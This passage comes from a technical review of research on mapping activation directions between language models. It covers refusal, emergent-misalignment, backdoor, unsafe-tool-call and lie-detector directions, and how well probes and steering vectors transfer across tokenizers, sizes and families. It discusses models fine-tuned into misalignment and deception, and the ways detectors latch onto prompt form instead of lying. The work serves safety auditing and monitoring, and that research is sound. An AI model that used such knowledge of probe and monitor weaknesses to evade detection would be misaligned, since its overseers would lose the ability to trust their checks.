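Instruction-tuned models receive each message in a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. Gemma's template labels the assistant's turn "model", while Qwen's and Llama's label it "assistant". If the user supplies no system message, Qwen2.5's template inserts one that names Qwen and Alibaba Cloud. The same question therefore reaches two models as different text, and the last token before the answer is part of the template.

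If every prompt uses the template, much of this difference is constant, and the map's offset can absorb it. But a map fitted on plain web text can't learn the difference. The greedy algorithm skips special tokens, so it provides no training pairs at some positions where an auditor may want to apply a probe. It would be sensible to add those pairs by hand, matching the final template token in one model with its counterpart in the other.

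Tokenizers also differ at the start of a text. Llama and Gemma normally put a start marker before the text and Qwen does not, so the first token may be a marker in one model and a word in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, and left out any activation more than twice the median length of its batch. In a least-squares fit, an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few such tokens could dominate the map.

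### Maps built from the vocabulary

Some methods match tokens across the two models' vocabularies instead of in running text. If both vocabularies contain the same token, these methods can directly pair the vectors that the models' output layers use to score it.

An early example is LM-Steer, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*. They learned a matrix $W$ that makes a model less toxic by replacing each output vector $e$ with $e + \epsilon We$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. If $c$ is the final activation, this changes the token's score by $\epsilon\,c\cdot We$. To use $W$ in another model, they fitted a linear map $H$ from the target's output vectors to the donor's. Putting $Hc'$ and $He'$ in place of $c$ and $e$ gives

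$$(Hc')\cdot W(He') = c'\cdot(H^\top W H)\,e',$$

so the target model needs the matrix $H^\top W H$.

Han and colleagues moved a matrix from GPT-2 large into the other GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which has the same tokenizer. They scored toxicity by taking the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging over prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, the transferred matrix lowered the score from 0.527 to 0.307, almost as far as a matrix trained for that model (0.296). In GPT-2 medium, the transferred matrix lowered the score only to 0.308, compared with 0.215 for the matrix trained for that model.

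In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between models on the output vectors of 100,000 shared tokens, then used it to transfer steering vectors from the middle of the network. They expected this to work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added early can still affect the output directly. The steering vectors covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models changed the 8B model's multiple-choice answers in much the same way as its own vectors did.

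Lee and colleagues tested only models that share a tokenizer, but Qwen and Llama may have enough tokens in common for the same method. Gorbett and Jana divide the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both vocabularies and get 0.643 for this pair, which implies roughly 110,000 shared tokens given the vocabulary sizes. Murphy and Brostow's experiments with single words suggest that a map fitted on shared tokens would work across families, though less well than one fitted on directions from the relevant layer.

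A shared tokenizer does not guarantee similar vectors. Lee and colleagues compared the angles between output vectors in models of different sizes. The angles agreed well within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but poorly within Gemma 2, even though all Gemma 2 models have the same vocabulary.

### Vocabulary overlap and text generation

Gorbett and Jana provide the most direct evidence that tokenizers matter. They fitted a linear map with an offset from one model's final activations to another's, then used the second model's output layer to generate text from the mapped activations. The first model therefore does nearly all the computation. Two language models graded the answers to 100 instructions on a scale of 1 to 10.

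| Donor | Target | Vocabulary overlap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.643 | 4.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.643 | 3.90 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.316 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | 0.316 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Apertus-8B | 0.316 | 3.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Gemma-3-12B | 0.057 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.063 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.83 |

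For comparison, Llama-3-8B gets 7.05 on its own. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the grade correlated at 0.82 with vocabulary overlap and at 0.90 with the share of tokens that were identical at the same position in the same text. Even successful pairs made errors that look tokenizer-related, such as writing "cats" as "C at s".

But overlap can't be the whole explanation. It is the same in both directions, yet transfer worked from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen and failed from Qwen to Mistral-Nemo. Gorbett and Jana attribute such asymmetries to weaker donors. That explains why the 1B Llama failed, but it hardly explains the failure of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the stronger models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B worked with Apertus, which has almost exactly the same vocabulary as Mistral-Nemo.

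The Gemma experiments also lack a test between two large Gemma models, so we can't tell whether the failures come from a foreign vocabulary or from something about Gemma's activations. The only Gemma donor had 270 million parameters, and it failed even with larger Gemma models as targets. The poor agreement between Gemma 2 models suggests that Gemma would be a difficult target even with a shared tokenizer.

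The overlap of 0.06 may be misleading. The vocabularies of Gemma and the older Mistral-7B, which also did badly, mark the space before a word with a different symbol than those of Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, so a comparison of the raw entries would count " dog" as two different tokens. Gorbett and Jana found only 23% of tokens identical at the same position for Gemma and Qwen, but 93% of Ognev and colleagues' matches were single tokens in all four models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. These tokenizers split ordinary English in nearly the same way.

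Gemma also does well once the texts are aligned. Ognev and colleagues used the shared dictionary to reconstruct Gemma's activations from the other three models' features. The reconstruction explained 78% of the variance, slightly more than the 73% to 75% for the other targets. Putting the reconstructed activations back into the target model made next-word prediction only slightly worse for every pair. Their dictionary is more flexible than a single linear map, which may partly explain why Gemma did well in this test.

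Tokenizers can still change what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, models trained on six-digit addition learned features for a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 and 10 if the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups, but not if each number was a single token. Arithmetic is an extreme case, though, and there is less reason to expect a similar effect for reckless advice. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares language models to trace their origins, found that a shared tokenizer makes models look more alike but does not account for all the similarity within a lineage.

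*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) provides 14 models that would allow a proper test of the tokenizer's effect. Each has about a billion parameters, and they share the same design and mix of training data but use different tokenizers, including those of Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and Gemma-2. If maps between these models got worse as vocabulary overlap fell, the tokenizer would be the likely cause. These models would probably be easier to map than models from different families, because they also started from the same initial weights.

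### Reading is less sensitive than writing

A probe does not generate text, so a tokenizer mismatch that ruins generated text may do it little harm. Gorbett and Jana's results support this. When they mapped Qwen2.5-7B into the 270M Gemma for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, the combination got 68% right, compared with 70% for Qwen alone.

They also tested classifiers on models that turn a whole text into one vector, including a pair made up of a Qwen model and a model built on Mistral-7B. In the generation test, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had an overlap of 0.061 and a grade of 1.13. Yet a news topic classifier trained on the Mistral vectors was 92.4% accurate on mapped Qwen vectors, against 92.6% on the originals. Accuracy fell more, from 87.9% to 78.5%, on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

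Gorbett and Jana report that generation worked only from the last one or two layers. This may not rule out transfer of misalignment directions, which researchers often take from the middle of the network, because the test passed the mapped activations straight to the target's output layer. That layer normally receives final-layer activations, so the target's own middle-layer activations might also fail the test. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred from a little under halfway through the network, including into Gemma.

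*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives another reason to think that a direction can have the same meaning under different tokenizers. It describes directions for detecting uncertainty in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, each built from that model's own output vectors. In all three models, the direction pointed towards words such as "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" and away from city names, which in Qwen included the Chinese names for Paris and Tokyo.

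As with Sadeghi and Becker's maps, the text used to fit the map also matters, perhaps more than the tokenizer. The news classifier lost 0.2 points when Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on news stories. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews instead, the same pair of models reached only 71.4%.

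## Does a direction found in a small model work in a larger one?

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so moving a direction between sizes should be easier than moving it between families. It would also save money, because an auditor could fine-tune a small model to misbehave, find the direction there, and map it into a larger model that is expensive to fine-tune.

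Moving a direction between the two sizes still requires a map, because models in the same family don't automatically share the same axes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides indirect evidence. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a preference for cats generated lists of numbers, and training another copy on those numbers raised its rate of cat answers from 2.0% to 67.7%. Training Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same numbers changed the rate by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. The signal in the numbers apparently depended on the weights of the model that generated them.

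### From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B

Bello and colleagues hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for some pair of layers a single linear map with an offset should predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's on any text. They call this the linear representation transferability hypothesis. It rests on the idea that both models use the same large set of features, and that each compresses them into its own smaller space.

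Bello and colleagues support this picture by comparing dictionaries of 16,384 feature vectors, one from each of the two Gemma models. The best linear map from the 9B dictionary to the 2B one left an error of about 114, far less than for random matrices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated dictionaries would leave about the same error if their feature vectors have length 1, as is standard. The 2B dictionary would then have a size of √16,384 = 128. The map has 3,584 coefficients to fit each column of 16,384 numbers, so it would explain about 22% of the squared size by chance and leave an error of 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were bigger.

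The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, transferred it between the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B models, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the steered answers were harmful. Vectors transferred either way worked about as well as the target model's own. However, each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, and they did not compare the transferred vectors with a random one.

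They also steered the 9B model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, once with its own vector and once with the 2B model's, and measured how well the two sets of preferences correlated across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for short-sighted reward-seeking to 0.98 for believing that no human is watching, with narcissism at 0.97. But the preferences would be correlated even if neither vector did anything, because the same model answered the same questions both times. The correlations therefore show that the two vectors' effects were not very different, but they don't show that either vector had a strong effect.

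Oozeer and colleagues independently transferred interventions for backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and for refusal, mostly with an autoencoder map. Their results with affine maps were mixed or negative. However, the successful transfers described below all use linear maps, so using a linear map does not seem to be the main obstacle to transfer within a model family.

### Is it easier to go up or down?

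In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared transfer from a smaller model to a larger one with transfer the other way. They ran text through part of one model, mapped its activations into the other at a middle or later layer, and had the second model predict the next token. Transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a prediction error 39% higher than the 9B model's own, while transfer from 9B to 2B gave an error only 8% higher than the 2B model's own. Transfer to the larger model also increased the error more in a pair of GPT-2 models (11% against 9%) and a pair of Pythia models (27% against 17%).

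This makes sense, because a map can't add information that the small model never computed. The difference in width matters less. Directions mapped from the 2B model span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, but even a random direction in the 9B model would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the closest direction in that span.

For steering, Chen and colleagues used directions that make a model answer in another language. They computed each direction from 100 pairs of parallel sentences in English and one of 20 other European languages, then steered the models on 163 English prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language for six of the languages.

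| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

The French row is strange because the 9B model's own vector hardly works but the transferred one works well. The model's own vectors also did poorly, at 17% or less, in nine other languages. These ten languages are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro), which suggests a fault in one batch of runs rather than a property of the languages. Success rates measured relative to the 9B model's own vectors therefore overstate how well transfer works for this group. In the other ten languages, the transferred vectors kept about 35% of the effect of the target's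 own vectors when moved from the smaller model to the larger, and 55% in the other direction.

Language vectors transferred better for languages that are more common in English web text. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on such text, which contains some German and very little Greek, so the weaker transfer for rarer languages may come from the maps rather than the small model. Misaligned answers are also rare in such text. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than the language vectors, especially from small models to large ones.

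There is less evidence for probes within a family. Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia-70m and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160m were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself. Sudakov and colleagues transferred hallucination probes, mostly between families, and found that they worked slightly better when the donor model was deeper. An auditor who wants to save money would usually need to transfer a probe from a small model to a large one, which is the harder direction.

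### Tests on newer and larger models

The largest jump in size so far is from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction that makes a reasoning model doubt itself less. He took 35 points in one solution where the small model was about to write something like "Wait", and had a companion model describe each activation in words. He then edited each description to predict that the solution would continue instead of predicting doubt, and had a second companion model turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

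Vitenko mapped this direction into three larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks while they solved 400 mathematics problems. The table shows how much shorter their output became.

| Target | Direction from 1.7B | Target's own difference in means | Random direction from 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.9% | 26.7% | −6.6% |
| 30B-A3B | 30.2% | 25.9% | −7.2% |
| 235B-A22B | 35.1% | not run | −3.5% |

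The donor saved 30.2%. The savings are similar across sizes partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each target to bring its saving close to the donor's on a separate set of problems. The first two columns also compare directions made by different methods. In a fairer comparison, where both directions were differences in means, the one mapped from the 1.7B model into the 8B model saved 22.0%, about four-fifths of what the 8B model's own direction saved. On competition problems, the edited direction lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in the larger models and by 7 in the donor, so the transfer did not cause the loss.

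Vitenko also tested reading, with a less encouraging result. He mapped activations from the 8B and 30B models into the small model and used the small model's companion model to describe them. Where the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting, the descriptions reflected that difference only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. They mostly described the shared text. A screen for misalignment has to detect what is peculiar to the suspect model, so this weakness could matter more for screening than for steering.

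*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe tool calls, a behaviour closer to misalignment. In one example, a user asks a hiring assistant to exclude candidates from poor neighbourhoods, and the model calls the program that does so. The direction comes from activations recorded just before the model answers, weighted by how often the answers contained an unsafe call. Bonás and colleagues fitted their maps on harmless requests only, and chose the layer and strength separately for each target. The table gives the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

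| Donor and target | Small model's direction, added | Target's own direction, added | Small model's direction, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not run |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The small model's direction worked far better than the target's own in Qwen and far worse in Llama. The target's own direction had twice the strength in Llama, which explains part of the gap there. Both Qwen models rarely made unsafe calls, so their directions are based on few examples, and the difference between those two directions may be partly due to chance.

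The transferred direction failed a test of specificity in Llama. Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels before computing a direction, so that it no longer separated unsafe from safe cases. Adding this direction to the 70B model raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the real direction did. Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, which suggests that the transferred directions were specific, but this is a weaker test because a random vector mostly points along dimensions that the model hardly uses. A direction from shuffled labels is still a mixture of real activations, which makes it a better control. Bello and colleagues and Vitenko did not use one. The reduction in Llama is also uncertain, since it ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the calls.

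### Does emergent misalignment look the same at every size?

A small model can supply a misalignment direction for a larger one only if it becomes misaligned in much the same way, even with a perfect map between the two. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that small models often do not. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and on secure code, and compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 neutral sentences. The gap in alignment between the versions tended to grow with model size (correlation 0.67) and was close to zero in the smallest models. Only two open models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs.

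With bad medical advice, the correlation with size was even higher, at 0.90, but all 12 models tested became misaligned. Bad medical advice is therefore a better way to produce a small donor model. But it may not give auditors the direction they need, because Li and colleagues found that the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly at right angles in Olmo. Syed obtained directions from insecure code in small models, but used a much narrower measure of misbehaviour.

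*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation between size and susceptibility across its eight models, which have 4 to 70 billion parameters. Two pairs of these models differ in size but belong to the same generation, Gemma-3 4B and 12B, and Qwen3 8B and 32B. Averaged over 13 datasets, fine-tuning worsened behaviour by 22% of the maximum possible amount in both Gemma models, 24% in Qwen3 8B and 20% in Qwen3 32B. The conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein may be smaller than it seems, because their correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion parameters.

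The kinds of misbehaviour were also similar within each model family. Across the eight behaviours in the benchmark, the average changes correlate at 0.96 between the two Gemma models and at 0.92 between the two Qwen models. But the correlation across families, between Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, is 0.87, so much of the agreement probably reflects which behaviours are easy to shift in any model. Deception, for example, increased the most in all four models.

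The training examples that cause the misalignment also overlap across model sizes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored how much each example contributed to emergent misalignment in one model, then used the scores to filter the training data of another. Within Qwen2.5, scores from the smallest model worked best for filtering the 3B model's data, and scores from the 3B model worked best for the 7B's. Transfer was uneven, and the best scores for a target model sometimes came from another family. The overlap makes a shared direction more plausible but does not establish one, because models can respond to the same examples without representing the result in the same way.

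A donor that is only slightly misaligned has a more practical problem, which is noise. Suppose its activations vary equally in all $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by a distance $g$ on average. With $n$ misaligned answers and many aligned ones, the estimated direction has a cosine with the true one of roughly

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + d\sigma^2/n}}.$$

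For a width of 2,048 and a gap of $3\sigma$, the cosine is 0.28 with 20 misaligned answers, 0.68 with 200 and 0.95 with 2,000. A donor that misbehaves 1% of the time would need to produce 20,000 answers to yield 200 misaligned ones. Real activations vary mostly in fewer dimensions, so fewer answers are probably enough. Sampling more answers reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the small model has learned something different from the large one.

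Some directions may also exist only in larger models. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. Nobody seems to have established a size below which a misalignment direction is missing. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was large enough to contain Vitenko's doubt direction, but directions for reckless advice or deception may require a larger model.

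### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an emergent-misalignment direction from a small model on a larger model in the same family. Syed transferred such directions between four families, but not between models of different sizes within a family.

The experiment would take fairly little compute, because misaligned Qwen2.5 derivatives of many sizes already exist. One could take the direction from a 7B derivative trained on bad medical advice, map it into the 32B model, and check whether it separates a misaligned 32B derivative from one trained on good medical advice. Comparing the mapped direction with the 32B model's own direction would show how much was lost in the transfer, and comparing it with a direction computed from shuffled labels would show whether the result was specific to misalignment.

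## Which safety-related directions have been transferred between families?

Researchers have transferred refusal between families more often than any other safety-related behaviour, helped by standard datasets of harmful requests and the ease of recognising a refusal. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated early on that steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors could be transferred. Later studies added lying, sycophancy, truthfulness and an "evil" persona, but they differ a great deal in how well they show that the transferred direction itself produced the results.

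### From four donor models to one score

Kim and Han tested ten behaviours in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each behaviour, they used 100 pairs of positive and negative prompts to compute the directions and another 100 pairs to test them. For refusal, the pairs were harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The "refusal" direction therefore describes the request, before the model has answered it.

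Suppose Mistral is the target and there are no labelled requests for it. Kim and Han take a refusal direction from each of the other four models, write it as a list of its cosines with the 300 anchor prompts, and average the four lists. They then compute a list of cosines for a new request in Mistral and score the request by the dot product of the two lists.

For example, with two donors and three anchors, the donors' lists might be (0.6, −0.2, 0) and (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), which average to (0.5, −0.3, 0.1). A request with cosines (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) in Mistral scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.29. A request with cosines (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores −0.20, so it looks less harmful than the first.

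Kim and Han's detection results come instead from a classifier that was trained on the donors' labelled prompts and learned a separate weight for each of the 300 cosines. In Mistral, it separated new harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.97. It did equally well on another set of requests, XSTest, but reached only 0.70 on JailbreakBench. Kim and Han attribute the lower score partly to the harmless half of JailbreakBench, which includes borderline prompts such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin.

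The test was repeated with each of the five models as the target. The table shows seven of the ten behaviours. The cosines measure how closely the lists from different models agree. "Four families" means all families except Gemma.

| Behaviour | Positive and negative prompts | Mean cosine, four families | AUROC, four families | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
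| Toxicity | toxic comments and news stories | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | maths problems and other exam questions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Factual knowledge | exam questions and opinion surveys | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | positive and negative reviews | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | angry and joyful messages | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

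Over all ten behaviours, the mean AUROC is 0.95 in the four families and 0.74 in Gemma. Several of the perfect scores come from comparing two sets of prompts that look quite different. For example, a detector can separate toxic comments from news stories by recognising news. Scores are lower where both sets are the same kind of text, as with reviews and emotional messages. Differences in the kind of text can't fully explain the high scores, because sycophancy and two kinds of social bias scored 0.96 to 1.00 with both sets from one dataset. But Kim and Han did not train a classifier on the words of the prompts alone, which would have shown how much the models' activations added.

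The cosines average 0.79 among the four families and 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Kim and Han give no corresponding average for different behaviours, such as refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen, so it is hard to judge whether 0.79 is high. Even unrelated directions could look somewhat alike, because all the lists give extra weight to whatever varies most among the anchors. A high cosine also didn't guarantee good detection. The directions for emotion and sycophancy agree equally well across families, but their AUROCs are 0.77 and 1.00 respectively.

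### Does the map need to have seen the behaviour?

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of transfer so far. It covers 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, the researchers fitted a ridge map between the two models' last-token activations and used it to transfer three kinds of direction.

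- The refusal direction is the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added it while the target answered 64 other harmless requests and counted how many it refused.
- The correctness direction comes from 50 questions with labelled answers. The target reads each question with each possible answer, and the direction picks the answer with the highest score. The test questions came from ARC, a science exam, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.
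- The sentiment direction separates positive from negative film reviews.

For the first two, they report recovery, which is the transferred direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. If the target model refuses 50 harmless requests with its own direction and 27 with the transferred one, recovery is 54%. A negative value means correct answers were picked less often with the transferred direction than without it. The table shows how these results depend on the texts used to fit the map.

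| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the same task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target's own sentiment direction was 89.5% accurate.

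The average recovery of 54% for refusal is the best evidence that refusal directions in different families correspond to each other. The map was fitted on ordinary questions, without harmful requests, and random donor directions sent through the same map recovered nothing. The average is uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from 37% to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues reached 102% by adding unlabelled harmful and harmless requests to the map's training texts. Sixteen of each were enough. As with the maps of Oozeer and colleagues, this makes success less informative, because the map has seen the kind of text that defines the direction. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that one could build the direction in the target model from the same prompts. The donor model adds little here because the labels are already known, since whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads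 it.

The results for ARC show that the map needs to be fitted on texts that closely match those the direction is applied to. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the transferred direction recovered only 16% of the gain. The map was fitted on questions alone, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. A misalignment direction computed from responses would have the same problem if the map were fitted only on prompts.

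Armstrong and colleagues propose a score for detecting such gaps in advance. Let the rows of $X$ be the donor's activations on the map's training texts, measured from their average, let $\alpha$ be the ridge penalty and let $\delta$ be the donor direction. The coverage of the direction is

$$c = \frac{\lVert S\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top X.$$

The matrix $S$ preserves the dimensions in which the training texts vary a lot and shrinks the others. Suppose it keeps 99% of the first coordinate and 20% of the second. The direction (3, 4) then becomes (2.97, 0.8), and its length falls from 5 to 3.08. Coverage is the ratio of these lengths, 0.62. Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery rose with coverage. Because coverage depends only on the donor, an auditor could compute it before testing anything in the target, but couldn't use it to detect that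 the target has no matching direction.

When the map was fitted on texts that included harmful and harmless requests, recovery averaged 102% both within and between families. It was at least 97% for every target whose own direction worked, including Gemma-2-9B, the outlier in Kim and Han's study. Gemma therefore does have a refusal direction that corresponds to those of the other families, and the anchor method seems to translate it badly. A lack of safety-related texts is probably not the reason, since 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks. More likely, the cause is that the anchor method, unlike ridge regression, doesn't correct for how much each dimension varies. Gemma was also a better donor than expected from its cosines. With Gemma as the only donor for Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for all four donors.

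### Refusal outside the transformer

All the models discussed so far are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026) also covers models with other designs, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. The researchers ran the same harmful and harmless requests through Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba, fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, and used it to transfer a probe for harmful requests.

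The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, even on requests matched for length and sentence structure. A classifier restricted to surface features scored 0.54 on those requests. Probes from Llama also reached 1.00 in RWKV-6, another model without attention, and in Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with an attention-free design. The shuffled controls scored 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2-7B.

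This is weaker evidence that the models share a representation than the paper claims. The paper argues that it is proof because a rotation has no freedom to create a direction, but for any two directions of equal length, some rotation turns one into the other. If the largest difference among the texts is between harmful and harmless requests, the Procrustes fit will align that difference in the two models even if they have little else in common.

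The controls do not fully settle whether the rotation carries over the source model's direction or merely finds the target's own. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, so the pairing clearly matters. But random mismatching also hides which target activations belong to harmful requests. Pairing each harmful request with a different harmful one would be a better control, because it would keep that information while removing the match between individual prompts. In another test, the researchers left out one category of harm at a time, and in the hardest category the transferred probe scored 0.75 and the target's own 0.78. A rotation that merely found the target's own direction would probably produce the same pattern.

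A test with few labelled prompts gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers used 4 to 64 labelled requests in the target model, either to compute a direction there directly or to fit the map for a direction from a donor with plenty of labels. When the test requests involved a kind of harm absent from the labelled ones, the transferred direction had the higher AUROC at every number of labels, by 0.032 to 0.046. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless requests, it caught 74.2% of the harmful ones in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed there. The donor must have supplied information that the few target prompts did not. The advantage disappeared when the test requests resembled the labelled ones.

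Removing a transferred refusal direction weakened refusals far more than removing a random direction transferred with the same map. The difference was smaller in RWKV-6 and unclear in one part of Zamba2.

The study also concludes that a refusal direction for steering should come from what a layer adds to the residual stream rather than from the stream itself. In its experiments, steering with directions from the residual stream produced repetitive, broken text. But Armstrong and colleagues also took their directions from the residual stream, and on average at most 0.4% of their steered outputs were broken. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of layer or the steering strength probably explains the difference.

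### How a lie detector can learn the form of the prompt

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a lie detector transfers between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. All three models answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to play a character in a story where the true answer is wrong. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts, trained a classifier on one model and applied it to the other two. Across the six pairs of training and test models, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

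The lying prompts are longer than the honest ones because they contain an extra instruction. To check whether length mattered, Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The detectors still worked between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

An AUROC of 0 means that the detector now scored nearly every honest answer as more like a lie than the actual lies. A detector that had stopped working would score 0.5. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations record both whether there is extra text before the question and whether the answer is a lie.

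| Case | Extra text | Lie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, plain question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, with story instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, with filler | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Extra text and lying always occur together in the training data, so the data can't show which one the classifier should use. Here the classifier gives a weight of 0.8 to the extra text and 0.2 to the lie. It separates the first two cases perfectly. But the filler affects the model more than the story instruction does, so the honest answer scores 1.6 and the lie only 1.

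Something like this may have happened in Phi-3. With the filler added, its honest and lying cases were 0.35 apart in anchor coordinates, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. Nyoma concludes that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler and leaves the pair unresolved. The filler may be a poor control for this model, but a detector that responds this strongly to it can't be measuring lying alone.

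Nyoma also trained detectors on the story format and tested them on a game in which the model has to make the user believe something false, and vice versa. When both the format and the family changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821, so the detectors do not depend entirely on the wording of one instruction. However, in both formats an instruction to mislead comes before the lies, and the detectors may respond to that instruction rather than to the lying. Prompts that tell a story character to give true answers would be a useful control, since they could match the lying prompts in length and style.

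Screening with this method would face another difficulty. Nyoma standardised each model's coordinates using that model's own mean and spread over honest and lying examples. An auditor does not know what mixture of honest and lying answers an unknown derivative will produce. If all its answers were honest, standardising them would still spread them around zero, and some could end up on the lying side.

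Nyoma also tried using the direction for steering within Qwen. Adding it made the model answer all eight test questions falsely by a loose criterion, but the answers were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, rather than plausible lies. Subtracting it when the model was lying never restored the true answer.

### Steering with personas and other concepts

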